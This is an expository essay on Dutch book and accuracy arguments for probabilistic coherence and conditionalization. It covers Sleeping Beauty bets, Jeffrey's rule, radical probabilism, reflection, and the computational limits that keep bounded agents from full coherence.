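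The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz takes Skyrms to have shown that the package principle objection doesn't seem to arise for conditionalization. Maher, however, answered that accepting a sure loss is irrational only if the agent had an option that was sure to turn out better. Given the plan to sell at 0.60, refusing today's bets is not such an option. It would leave the agent 0.60 ahead if the result is positive and the patient is healthy, but 0.40 behind if the patient has the disease. Making no trades on either day would beat the sure loss in every case, and only the plan to sell at 0.60 rules that out, so the fault is in the plan and not in today's decision to accept the bets.

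### Sure losses and sure gains

The agent with credences 1/3 and 1/3 lost money because the bettor bought both bets from it. If she had sold it both bets at the same prices, it would have paid 2/3 and collected 1, gaining 1/3 however the coin fell. An agent with coherent credences can't make a sure gain from bets it considers exactly fair, since any set of them has an expected value of zero. So if exposure to sure losses is a reason to be coherent, the chance of sure gains looks like an equally good reason to be incoherent. Hájek calls this the "Czech Book Argument".

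Hájek's repair is to say that the agent should accept favourable bets, whose price is better than its credence requires, as well as fair ones. A coherent agent with credence 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in not-heads will then also buy both bets at 1/3 and make the same sure gain. Incoherence no longer has any special advantage, but it still exposes an agent to a sure loss that a coherent agent avoids. Every fair or favourable bet has an expected value of at least zero by a coherent agent's credences, so no finite set of such bets can lose in every outcome.

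The repair restores the asymmetry, but how much a sure loss matters still depends on the circumstances. An incoherent agent surrounded by generous bettors would do well. Some sure losses are also worth taking, since losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

Sometimes an agent can avoid exposure to a Dutch book only by giving up something reasonable. Vann McGee (1999) constructed an infinite Dutch book against any agent that spreads its credence over infinitely many possibilities and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Both features seem permissible. McGee concluded that no rational plan of action is available in such situations, but one could equally conclude that exposure to a Dutch book is not always a sign of irrationality.

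### Two values for the same thing

Even if beliefs cause serious practical harm, they might not be faulty as beliefs. Christensen imagined Bayesian Thought Police who torture anyone whose credences violate the laws of probability. Everyone would then have a good reason to be coherent, but that reason would have nothing to do with whether incoherent beliefs are bad as beliefs. The prospect of losing money to a bettor might be the same kind of reason.

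Ramsey's main complaint was that an incoherent person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". Selling a bet on heads together with a bet on not-heads is the same as promising to pay 1 for certain. The agent in the coin example asks only 2/3 for the two bets, but it would want 1 for the promise. Ramsey mentioned the cunning bettor only in passing, and on the reading that Skyrms and Brad Armendt developed, the bettor merely dramatizes this conflict. The agent gives two different values to the same thing, and both values guide its choices, which Armendt calls "divided-mind inconsistency".

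This reading answers several of the earlier objections. The agent assigns two values to the same thing whether or not it meets a bettor or accepts her offers, and a sure gain reveals the conflict as clearly as a sure loss.

The reading on which a guaranteed loss shows that someone has given two values to the same thing doesn't fit every violation of the probability laws. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof may have credence 0.9 in it. If she sells a bet that pays 1 if the theorem is true for 0.90, she is certain to lose 0.10. Yet, as Vineberg points out, she need not have given two values to anything. Hájek asks whether a person who fails to notice that two sentences are logically equivalent is inconsistent, or merely falls short of logical omniscience. The reading also needs the package principle, because a pair of bets is worth the same as a single equivalent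 bet only if the pair's value is the sum of the values of the two bets.

Christensen wanted to find a fault in the beliefs alone. If someone is more confident of P than of "P or Q", he found it implausible that the fault is fundamentally in her preferences. He therefore considered "simple agents", who value only money and value it linearly. He argued that if a simple agent's credences sanction bets that are logically guaranteed to lose, those credences are defective, and that the same credences must be defective in anyone.

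Vineberg rejects the last step. A simple agent's credences sanction bets only in combination with its preferences, so the argument shows a fault in the combination, and the same credences might be harmless with different preferences. She accepts the more modest conclusion that, given the usual link between credences and the value of bets, incoherence makes an agent's way of evaluating its options self-defeating. This is a fault in any agent that uses its credences to make decisions, even if it isn't purely a fault of belief.

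### Sleeping Beauty

Some guaranteed losses are clearly due to the way an agent evaluates bets. The best-known examples come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. "Halfers" think her credence in heads should then be 1/2, and "thirders" think 1/3.

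Christopher Hitchcock proposed a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. On Sunday a bookie sells Beauty, for 15, a bet that pays 30 on tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her, for 10, a bet that pays 20 on heads. She loses 5 however the coin lands. If it lands heads, she wakes once, pays 25 in total and collects 20. If it lands tails, she wakes twice, pays 35 and collects 30.

A bettor can also make a thirder lose 5, but only if he knows when it is Monday, which Beauty doesn't. He sells her, for 15 on Sunday, a bet that pays 30 on heads, and then, for 20 on Monday, a bet that pays 30 on tails. If he didn't know the day, he might sell her the second bet twice after tails, and she would gain 5. And if she knew that he made the second offer only on Mondays, she could infer the day from it. Her credence in tails would then fall to 1/2, and she would refuse to pay 20. Hitchcock's Dutch book against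 halfers meets his requirement that the bettor be able to go through the same sleep and memory loss as Beauty, but this one against thirders does not.

Even the fair book doesn't guarantee a loss for every halfer. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what you would expect to happen given that you perform it, while causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause. A halfer who follows the evidential theory reasons that if she buys the bet on waking, she buys it on both days in the tails case. Her expected return is therefore 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20, a loss of 5, so she refuses. Briggs proved in 2010 that evidential halfers and causal thirders are both immune to such books, implicitly assuming that Beauty has the same information each time she wakes.

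Conitzer drops that assumption in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015). His Beauty always wakes on both days. One fair coin determines whether her room on Monday is white or black. A second determines whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, the bettor sells her a bet for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet for 24 that pays 33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

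| | Second coin "grey" | Second coin "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| First bet on waking | −24 | +9 |
| Second bet on waking | no bet | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

When Beauty wakes in a white room, halfers and thirders should agree that her credence in "opposite" is 2/3. A causal decision theorist values the bet's payout at 2/3 × 33, or 22, and declines to pay 24. An evidential decision theorist treats her decision as evidence of what she would do in a black room, where her situation is parallel. If she accepts, she expects to gain 18 over the two days if the coin landed "opposite" and to lose 24 if it didn't. Her expected gain is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24, or 4, so she buys the bet, and she would buy it in a black room for the same reason.

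Her mistake is a kind of selection bias. Accepting in a black room costs her money only if Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, and seeing a white room rules that out. The bettor knows no more than she does, and she accepts his bets even if he explains his whole strategy in advance. A causal decision theorist with the same credences avoids the loss, so this Dutch book reveals a fault in her decision theory, not in her credences.

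She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable unless she has some special reason to think the colour affects her decisions. She also can't simply blame her memory, because the same loss can occur without forgetting. In Conitzer's example, two psychological twins share a betting account and want the same thing. One wakes in the white room and the other in the black room, and they too lose 2 if they are evidential decision theorists. He admits that a Dutch book against two people is less clearly a sign of irrationality. But the twins, unlike the husband and wife who disagree about a proposition, have no conflict of opinion for a bettor to exploit.

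### Accuracy instead of money

A rival standard judges credences by their distance from the truth and doesn't involve bets. The Brier score counts a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the agent's credences, so a lower score is better. Credences of 1/3 in heads and 1/3 in not-heads score (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 5/9, whether the coin lands heads or tails. Credences of 1/2 and 1/2 score 1/2, so they are more accurate however the coin lands. This is called accuracy dominance, and James Joyce argued in 1998 that all incoherent credences are subject to it.

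The two standards are closely related in this case. The better credences are each 1/6 higher. If a bettor buys one sixth of a unit bet on each proposition from the agent, the agent loses 1/18 however the coin falls, which is the difference between 5/9 and 1/2. Under squared error, the differences between incoherent credences and the nearest coherent ones can always serve as the stakes for a Dutch book.

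Hilary Greaves and David Wallace (2006) extended the approach to updating by asking which plan an agent should expect to make its credences most accurate. In the medical example, the agent has credence 0.8 in the disease given a positive result. If it plans to adopt credence c after such a result, its expected squared error given that result is 0.8(1 − c)² + 0.2c². The expected error is 0.20 if the agent plans to move to 0.6, and it is lowest, at 0.16, if the agent plans to move to 0.8. The agent should therefore expect to be most accurate by conditionalizing.

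That argument evaluates the plan by the agent's present credences. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, instead evaluate the credences and the plan together, by adding the inaccuracy before the evidence arrives to the inaccuracy afterwards. The medical example has three possibilities: a positive result with the disease, a positive result without it, and a negative result. The agent's credences in them are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Compare it with a second agent that has credences of 0.34, 0.17 and 0.49 and moves to 2/3 on a positive result, as conditionalization requires. Their total scores are as follows:

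| | Positive, disease | Positive, no disease | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that moves to 0.6 | 0.940 | 1.940 | 0.420 |
| Agent that conditionalizes | 0.927 | 1.933 | 0.405 |

The second agent is more accurate in every case. In *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, Nielsen (2021) found a counterexample to one claim in Briggs and Pettigrew's general theorem. Their argument is therefore unsound as it stands, and Nielsen explored how to recover a sound version.

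The accuracy arguments don't rely on a bettor or the package principle, but they depend on the right measure of accuracy. If error is measured by absolute differences instead of squared ones, the credences (1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2) both have a total error of 1, so neither is more accurate. Under the same measure, the medical agent would minimize expected error by becoming certain of the disease after a positive result. Defenders exclude this measure by requiring measures to be strictly proper, meaning that anyone with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any alternative. This requirement is not obviously less contentious than the betting argument's assumptions about value.

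Some versions also assume that accuracy is the only thing that matters about beliefs. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) doubt this in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, though they grant that the assumption has led to significant theorems.

Non-exploitability and accuracy both favour plans to conditionalize and credences that obey the laws of probability. Accuracy dominance, like the betting theorems, allows a coherent agent to have credence 0.99 that a fair coin will land heads, because no other credences are more accurate both if it lands heads and if it lands tails. The two standards can conflict when evidence is uncertain. The betting theorems support Jeffrey's rule in such cases, but Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) argue in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* that following it violates the norm of minimizing inaccuracy.

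## Changing one's mind without a fixed updating rule

Lewis's bettor can take money from an agent that doesn't conditionalize only if she knows in advance how it will respond to the evidence. Often the agent itself doesn't know. Abram Demski gives the example of someone who sees a convincing proof that P = NP, a mathematical claim that most experts expect to be false. If asked beforehand what they would believe after seeing such a proof, they may sensibly answer that they'd have to think about it.

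In 2020, Demski restated a theory that Richard Jeffrey had named radical probabilism. According to Bradley's *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (2005), radical probabilists deny both that inquiry has an ideal, unbiased starting point and that only the learning of certainties can justify a change of belief. Jeffrey was reacting to the philosopher C. I. Lewis (no relation to David Lewis), who held that nothing could be probable unless something was certain. Someone who glimpses a chair in a dim room may become fairly confident that it is green without being able to name any certainty that justifies exactly that much confidence. A defender of conditionalization can reply that the person is certain how the chair looked to her, but Jeffrey doubted that people know their own visual impressions so precisely.

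### Where the argument for conditionalization stops

Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, points out that Lewis's theorem applies to an agent's strategy for changing its credences, rather than to the credences it holds at two different times. An agent may hold one set of credences and later another without having decided beforehand how to change them.

Demski classifies belief changes by whether the agent becomes certain of a single proposition that sums up everything it learns, and by whether it knows beforehand how it would respond. An agent that meets both conditions must conditionalize or face a sure loss. An agent that knows its response but remains uncertain of the evidence must follow Jeffrey's rule. Both rules are rigid, meaning that they leave credences conditional on the evidence unchanged. If the agent can't foresee its response, the arguments for these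 rules don't apply, and those conditional credences may change too. Demski calls an update that changes them a fluid update.

Someone who had studied the agent might predict its responses better than it could and profit from them. Her profit would not count against the agent, just as it would not if she had bet on a coin she had already seen. This is less clear if the agent could have predicted the change itself by thinking harder, which is a problem about the limits on what an agent can compute.

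### Jeffrey's rule and the order of evidence

Suppose an experience moves an agent's credence in B to c and leaves its credences conditional on B and on not-B as they were. Its new credence in any proposition X is then

P_new(X) = c × P(X | B) + (1 − c) × P(X | not-B).

This is a weighted average of the credences the agent would have on learning that B is true and on learning that B is false. When c is 1, the rule reduces to conditionalization.

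Unlike conditionalization, Jeffrey's rule can give different results when the same inputs arrive in a different order. For example, an agent might consider A and B equally likely, and consider each more likely if the other is true. One experience sets its credence in B to 0.6, and a second sets its credence in A to 0.6.

| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
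| Start | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Set B to 0.6 | 0.480 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.320 | 0.560 | 0.600 |
| Then set A to 0.6 | 0.514 | 0.086 | 0.109 | 0.291 | 0.600 | 0.623 |

If the agent starts with A instead, it ends with B at 0.6 and A at about 0.62. In either order, the first step also raises the probability of the other proposition to 0.56, so the second step only has to raise it from there to 0.6.

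The computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred to describe an experience by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the experience is if a proposition is true than if it is false. In this method, called virtual evidence, the agent multiplies its credence in each possibility by the matching likelihood and rescales the results to add to 1. A ratio of 3 to 2 in favour of B takes B from 0.5 to 0.6, as before. A further ratio of 3 to 2 in favour of A leaves both A and B at about 0.656. The order of the updates makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same product either way.

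The two methods disagree because Jeffrey's instruction specifies the new credence in A, 0.6, while Pearl's ratio specifies how much the experience should change it. Before the second experience, the credence in A is already 0.56, and multiplying its odds by 3/2 raises it to 0.656. A Jeffrey update that set A to 0.656 would have matched Pearl's result.

Bradley uses this distinction to defend Jeffrey's rule. A lecturer finds an unsigned essay and, recognizing the handwriting, is 90 percent sure that a particular student wrote it. He then reads a message from that student saying that his essay will probably be late, and the lecturer's credence drops to 30 percent. Had he read the message first, his credence that the student's essay would be there might have gone to 10 percent and then risen to 30 when he found the essay. He ends at 30 percent in either order, but the intermediate credences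 differ because each depends on what he believed just before.

Virtual evidence is also convenient when the agent can't say what the evidence was. In Demski's example, you have an ancient artefact and 3 to 1 odds that people on Earth made it rather than aliens. A metallurgist runs tests that you don't understand and reports that the results are four times as probable if the artefact comes from Earth as they are if aliens made it. An anthropologist judges its style to be half as probable if it comes from Earth. Together their reports favour Earth by 2 to 1, so your odds become 6 to 1, and your credence rises from 0.75 to about 0.86. You don't need a prior credence in the test results, which the usual definition of conditional credence as a ratio would require. But the reports have to be independent, and they may not be if both experts are keen on aliens.

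Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, shows that whether non-exploitability requires Jeffrey's rule depends on what the agent expects to learn. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in Q given B and 0.2 in Q given not-B. Tomorrow its credence in B will change, and the day after it will learn whether B is true. If it learns only about B along the way, its credence in Q will end up at either 0.9 or 0.2. Tomorrow's credence in Q must therefore be the average of these, weighted by tomorrow's credence in B. If tomorrow's credence in B is 0.6, the credence in Q must be 0.62, which is the value Jeffrey's rule gives. The argument fails without the assumption that the agent learns only about B, and Skyrms notes that the argument for conditionalizing on B needs a similar assumption.

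In a finite setting, any change of credence counts as a Jeffrey update on a fine enough set of possibilities, provided no credence rises from zero. For example, an agent that jumped straight from the first row of the table to the last would be following the rule, applied to all four possibilities. The rule therefore excludes such changes only if something else determines which propositions the experience was about.

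### The constraint that survives

An agent that follows Jeffrey's rule can still be exploited. Suppose an agent with credence 0.5 in X knows that tomorrow its credence will be either 0.6 or 0.8, and that it will adjust its other credences by the rule. A bettor can buy a bet on X from the agent today for 0.50 and sell it back tomorrow for at least 0.60, without knowing which credence the agent will adopt or why.

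Skyrms derives a constraint on belief change from a fact about market prices. Suppose an apple costs $1 today and an orange costs $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1, and an apple will cost $1 or $2. A trader can sell an orange today for delivery tomorrow, buy two apples with the money and keep the remaining dollar. At worst, tomorrow she swaps one apple for the orange she owes and keeps the other. Traders can make a guaranteed profit like this unless today's prices are a weighted sum of tomorrow's possible prices, with no negative weights. For the prices of bets on a proposition, this means that today's credence must lie between the lowest and the highest credence the agent might have tomorrow.

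An agent usually has opinions about how likely its possible future credences are, and these tighten the constraint so that its present credence must equal its expected future credence. Suppose it has credence 0.7 in rain but thinks that tomorrow its credence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. Its expected future credence is then 0.6. By the agent's own credences, a claim that pays tomorrow the dollar amount equal to its credence in rain at that time is worth $0.60 today. The bettor buys this claim from the agent for $0.60 and sells the agent a bet that pays $1 if it rains for $0.70. Tomorrow she uses the claim's payout to buy back the bet at the agent's new credence, and she keeps the $0.10 difference whichever credence the agent has adopted.

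| | Tomorrow's credence is 0.9 | Tomorrow's credence is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sells the claim for 0.60 and pays out on it | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Agent buys the bet on rain for 0.70 and sells it back | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The agent loses the same amount at any other future credence r. It pays r on the claim and receives r for the bet, so those payments cancel, leaving only the 0.10 loss from today's prices (0.60 − 0.70). If its expected future credence were higher than its present one, the bettor would reverse every trade.

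This bettor needs no updating rule, only two prices today and one tomorrow. Rescorla's objection to van Fraassen's Dutch book therefore also applies here, since the agent's credence tomorrow may not be known to anyone. The objection has less force against an agent that posts its prices. Tomorrow's prices are then facts about the world, as Skyrms observes, and any bets on them will be settled tomorrow.

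A similar trade puts a limit on fluid updates. In the medical example, the agent has credence 0.5 in a positive result and 0.8 in the disease given that result. Suppose it has no plan for a positive result but expects its credence in the disease would then average 0.6. A claim that pays this future credence if the result is positive, and nothing otherwise, is worth 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. A bet that pays 1 if the result is positive and the patient has the disease is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. The bettor buys the claim from the agent and sells the agent the bet, which leaves her 0.10 ahead. If the result is negative, both are worthless and she keeps the 0.10. If it is positive and the agent is certain of this, the claim pays exactly enough for her to buy back the bet, so she still keeps the 0.10. Lewis's bettor gained the same amount by knowing the agent's rule.

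The agent may still end up at 0.7 or 0.9 after a positive result, as long as its expected credence given that result is 0.8. Demski phrases this as advice not to violate Bayes' rule predictably, though he warns that a precise version may need further conditions.

Over an endless succession of days, the constraint requires an agent's credences to form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value always equals the present one. Skyrms credits Sandy Zabell (2002) with deriving from this a version of the result that an agent's credences must eventually settle down, even if the agent makes only finitely many bets at a time. In the same paper, Skyrms also derives reflection itself without assuming any model of how beliefs change, using a ticket whose price tomorrow depends on the agent's own credence tomorrow.

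### Reasoning and pills

No single change of belief can violate the constraint on expected credence, unless the credence started at 0 or 1. An agent that is 60 percent confident of rain may wake up 90 percent confident, be unable to say why, and still satisfy the constraint. The constraint therefore seems to permit arbitrary changes of belief. In response to a general form of this worry, *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) argues that Jeffrey can treat probabilities as subjective and still treat some probabilistic judgements as better than others.

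Demski answers that an agent doesn't consider all changes to its beliefs equally good. It trusts its own reasoning, even though it can't foresee where that reasoning will lead, but not a psychedelic pill that would rewrite its beliefs arbitrarily. On his account, two people can each reason impeccably and still not trust each other's conclusions. A sequence that starts with one person's credences and continues with the other's may then be irrational, even though each original sequence was sound.

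That distinction is sensible, but betting losses don't reveal it. The woman who may be drugged tonight has a credence of 0.01 that she can fly, but her expected credence tomorrow is 0.50, so the bettor's trade on expected credence costs her 0.49 for certain. A credulous woman who trusts the drug has a credence of 0.99 that she can fly on the supposition that she takes it and 0.01 on the supposition that she doesn't, which makes 0.50 overall. Her expected credence tomorrow is the same, so the bettor can't exploit her. If tomorrow's credence means whatever the person will then believe, the sensible woman fails the non-exploitability standard and the credulous one meets it.

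The constraint gives the right answer only if it is limited to credences that the agent reaches by reasoning it trusts, which excludes the drugged credence. But the bettor can trade with the woman as easily after the drug as before, so the trades provide no basis for excluding that credence. When a reader asked how the distinction follows from the axioms, Demski replied that it doesn't, and that he was describing what he saw as their sensible interpretation. He also admits that people can't specify exactly which processes would continue their own reasoning and which would disrupt it.

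Suppose a less dramatic pill moves your credence in rain tomorrow from 0.6 to either 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability, regardless of the weather. Your expected future credence is still 0.6, so you meet the constraint. A good weather forecast might move your credence in the same way, but the two differ when you act on the result. Suppose someone will sell you a bet for 0.80 that returns 1 if it rains. You'll buy it only if your credence has risen to 0.9. After the forecast, the bet is then worth 0.90, so today you expect to gain 0.05 from hearing the forecast. After the pill, the bet is still worth only 0.60 by your present credences, so you expect to lose 0.10.

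This test is related to an argument from the value of information, which doesn't involve a bettor and holds that learning shouldn't foreseeably lead to worse decisions. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) uses that argument to support reflection and the martingale principle, alongside arguments from diachronic coherence and expected accuracy. The test correctly rejects the random pill, but only because you already believe that forecasts track the weather and the pill doesn't. An agent that believed the pill was a reliable forecaster would expect to gain from taking it. Non-exploitability can require an agent to be consistent with its own view of which processes are trustworthy, but it can't show whether that view is right.

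### Evidence hidden from view

Changes of belief that look unexplained from outside might still come from conditionalizing on evidence the onlooker can't see. Demski imagines a roommate who conditionalizes perfectly on everything she observes. You hear some of her opinions but can't follow every observation, so her credences seem to you to change without explanation. You can still check whether they drift in a predictable direction. Skyrms had earlier described a similar case, in which an engineer can see a machine's credences change but can't read the machine language in which it may be conditionalizing.

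Huttegger (2024) proves in *Superconditioning* that one can represent a change in an agent's credences as conditionalizing on some proposition, perhaps one that the agent has no concept of, if and only if its present credences are a weighted average of the credences it might have next. The proof extends a 1982 theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell about a move to a single new set of credences.

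Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in rain and will move to 0.9 or 0.3. We can invent a hidden signal that is equally likely to be high or low. We assign credence 0.45 to rain and a high signal, 0.05 to no rain and a high signal, 0.15 to rain and a low signal, and 0.35 to no rain and a low signal. The total for rain is still 0.6. Conditionalizing on a high signal raises it to 0.9, and conditionalizing on a low signal lowers it to 0.3.

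The weights needn't be the agent's own credences about its future. If it had credence 0.7 in rain today, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would work, although an agent that thought the two outcomes equally likely would still lose 0.10 to the bettor. If it had credence 0.95, no weights would work. Huttegger concludes that such a change couldn't have come from learning and is, at least to a first approximation, irrational.

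Huttegger's theorem narrows an old disagreement. David Lewis thought that ideally rational agents always conditionalize, and that Jeffrey's rule was advice for fallible people who might mistake their evidence. The theorem shows that a person who follows Jeffrey's rule and respects the averaging condition has an ideal counterpart who conditionalizes. In an earlier book chapter, *Radical Probabilism*, Huttegger (2017) used reflection and the martingale principle to extend consistency over time to models of bounded learners, whose information may not be expressible as a proposition.

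The hidden signal is still only a mathematical possibility. The random pill moves an agent with credence 0.6 to 0.9 or 0.3, so it passes the same test as the forecast. Huttegger claims only that the averaging condition is necessary for rational learning, and the pill shows that it isn't sufficient. The signal also doesn't help the agent decide what to believe, because the agent can work out the signal's probabilities only after listing the credences it is supposed to explain.

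### Changes in conditional belief

Bradley accepts much of Jeffrey's theory but thinks philosophers have neglected another way beliefs change. An agent may revise how strongly one thing supports another without conditionalizing on any fact.

The agent from the earlier example has credences of 0.4 in A and B, 0.1 in A without B, 0.1 in B without A, and 0.4 in neither. Its credence in B given A is therefore 0.8. If someone persuades it to raise this to 0.9, Bradley's rule for such cases, which he calls Adams conditioning, redistributes credence only among the possibilities in which A is true. The agent's credence in A and B rises to 0.45, its credence in A without B falls to 0.05, and its total credence in A stays at 0.5.

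One could instead treat learning "if A, then B" as learning only that A isn't true without B. Conditionalizing on that fact rules out "A only" and lowers the credence in A from 0.5 to about 0.44. McNamara (2024) objects that learning a conditional shouldn't always make one doubt its antecedent, and cites an example by Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn in which confidence in the antecedent seems to go up. Adams conditioning would get that example wrong too, since it leaves the credence in the antecedent unchanged.

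Bradley argues that no rigid rule covers every case, because a change in belief can be a reason to change a conditional belief, and vice versa. Demski found one of Bradley's examples baffling, and said in a discussion headed *Are there any other detailed descriptions of what a “Jeffrey update” might look like* that it wasn't clear why an agent could predictably violate rigidity. The puzzle is real, because an agent that foresees such a violation is exposed to Lewis's bets.

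Yablo (2026) argues for non-rigid updating in *Fine-Grained Evidence*. When people learn that something is true, they may also change their minds about what makes it true. You might learn that one of two sisters is at home by hearing the piano, which only the elder plays well. Your credence that it's the elder, given that one of them is in, then rises. A defender of conditionalization would say that you learned more than that one of them is at home, and that you should conditionalize on all of it. That seems right if you can state the rest, and the change then doesn't threaten rigidity. Yablo instead treats the way a proposition is true as part of what the agent learns, so two propositions that are true in exactly the same circumstances can justify different updates.

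### Where the updates come from

Conditionalization determines what an agent should believe given a prior and some evidence, whereas radical probabilism only specifies which patterns of belief to avoid. Demski compares an agent's credence on this view to a particle drifting in a fluid. The theory describes the particle's path but almost nothing about the fluid.

The complaint can be stated more precisely as a dilemma. If the theory supplied a formula for updating, the agent would know how it was going to update, and by the betting arguments it would have to follow a rigid rule again. If the theory supplies no formula, it seems to give no guidance. Bradley in effect accepts the second option. He regards conditionalization and its relatives as tools in what Jeffrey called the "art of judgment", to be used where their conditions hold, and not as valid rules of inference. That may satisfy a person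 who already has some judgment, but it is little help to someone who wants to build a reasoner from scratch.

Demski rejects the first half of the dilemma. An agent can know its own formula and still be unable to predict the result, because working out the result may take all the time it has. A program that searches for proofs follows fixed instructions, but there may be no quicker way to learn its result than to run it. An agent's updates can therefore be fluid even though a rule produces each one. The logical induction algorithm is a worked-out example of such a rule.

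## Why a bounded agent cannot avoid every sure loss

An agent that has not worked out the 87,653rd digit of π has good reason to give credence 0.1 to the claim that it is a 7, since each of the ten digits seems to turn up about a tenth of the time. A bettor with a computer can still take the agent's money without risk by calculating the digit first. If it is a 7, she buys a bet on the claim from the agent for 0.10 and collects 1. If it isn't, she sells the agent the same bet for 0.10 and never has to pay out.

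The digits of π, unlike a coin toss that the bettor has already seen, could not have turned out differently, so the agent loses in every possible outcome. The usual limit on what the bettor may know covers only contingent facts, so it doesn't exclude a bettor who knows the digits. The philosopher Ellery Eells notes in "Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence" (1990) that detecting incoherence takes only logical and mathematical sophistication. Anyone who knows a theorem that the agent doubts can therefore make a Dutch book against the agent, and only a logically omniscient agent is safe.

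*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the same digit to show how much the laws of probability require. If A implies B, an agent's credence in A must not exceed its credence in B. If the digit is a 7, this fact follows from arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

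Conditionalization can't help an agent reach this state. Someone who calculates the digit learns something by thinking rather than by observing the world. The classical theory can't represent this kind of learning, because a coherent agent already has credence 1 in every theorem, and conditionalizing on something she is already certain of doesn't change her credences.

### Weaker versions of coherence

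The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, he proposed a weaker coherence condition for limited reasoners, and the idea that the method of assigning probabilities should be computable goes back at least to him.

In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Leonard Savage observed that a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π has to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. If she can win or lose at most a dollar on the bet and the computation would cost five, she does better to remain ignorant. Savage wanted an extension of probability theory that took such costs into account.

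Hacking's "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability", from the same year, weakened the axioms themselves. Classically, a sentence must have credence 1 if it cannot be false. Hacking required this only if the agent knows that the sentence is true. He likewise required the credence in "A or B" to equal the sum of the separate credences only if the agent knows that A and B are not both true. He used "know" in a strict sense, in which a person can know p and know that p implies q but still not know q, because she hasn't thought of putting them together.

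Hacking adjusted the betting argument to match. His bettor knows no more than the agent about logic, just as the classical bettor knows no more about the facts, so he would disqualify the woman who calculated the digit. Eells objects that this excludes too much. If the agent hasn't noticed an incoherence in its credences, the bettor can't have noticed it either. An incoherent agent then counts as rational as long as it is unaware of the incoherence, and it can stay unaware by never checking. A defender of Hacking could still criticize the agent for failing to think when the decision mattered and thinking would have taken little effort. That seems right, but the criticism then rests on the value of thinking rather than the threat of a sure loss.

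Daniel Garber took a different approach in 1983, in response to the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew about a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, and they counted it as strong evidence for the theory. Yet if an agent is already certain of some evidence, conditionalizing on it can't raise its credence in a theory. Garber argued that discovering that the theory implies the evidence can raise that credence, though a logically omniscient agent would already know this and so could not discover it.

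Garber allowed for it by requiring omniscience only about truth-functional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". He treated "A implies B" as a simple sentence that could have almost any credence, except that an agent certain of both A and "A implies B" must also be certain of B.

Eells thinks that Garber chose the wrong boundary between the logical truths an agent must be certain of and those it need not be. Garber's agent must be certain of every truth-functional tautology, including those too long for anyone to recognize, but it need not be certain that everything red is red, because that sentence depends on the logic of "every". The same problem would arise if the agent had to be omniscient about a richer logic, since any such logic contains very complicated truths and leaves out some very simple ones.

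Eells wanted a theory that tolerates more logical mistakes than Garber's and fewer than Hacking's, and he set out to characterize one without constructing it. His examples suggest that whether a mistake is tolerable depends on how much work it takes to see that the sentence is true, whatever kind of logic the sentence belongs to.

### Why more effort is not enough

Checking credences carefully enough to rule out sure losses can take more computation than a bounded agent has. Suppose an agent has credences in sentences built from simple ones with "and", "or" and "not". Its credences are coherent if probabilities can be assigned to the possible combinations of truth and falsity of the simple sentences so that they match every credence. Ten simple sentences have 1,024 combinations, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. Each new simple sentence doubles the work of going through every combination,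 so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more.

Cleverer methods exist, but probably none is fast in every case. Computer scientists call this problem probabilistic satisfiability, and George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Such a method exists only if P = NP, which most experts doubt.

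The problem is hard even for an agent whose only credence is a credence of 1 in a long formula. This credence is coherent if and only if some assignment of truth values to the variables makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

The example also shows that aiming for approximate coherence doesn't remove the difficulty. If no combination makes the formula true, a bettor can sell the agent a bet on it for 1 and keep the whole price. If some combination does, there is no Dutch book against that credence. The agent's guaranteed loss is either its whole stake or nothing, and telling which is as hard as before.

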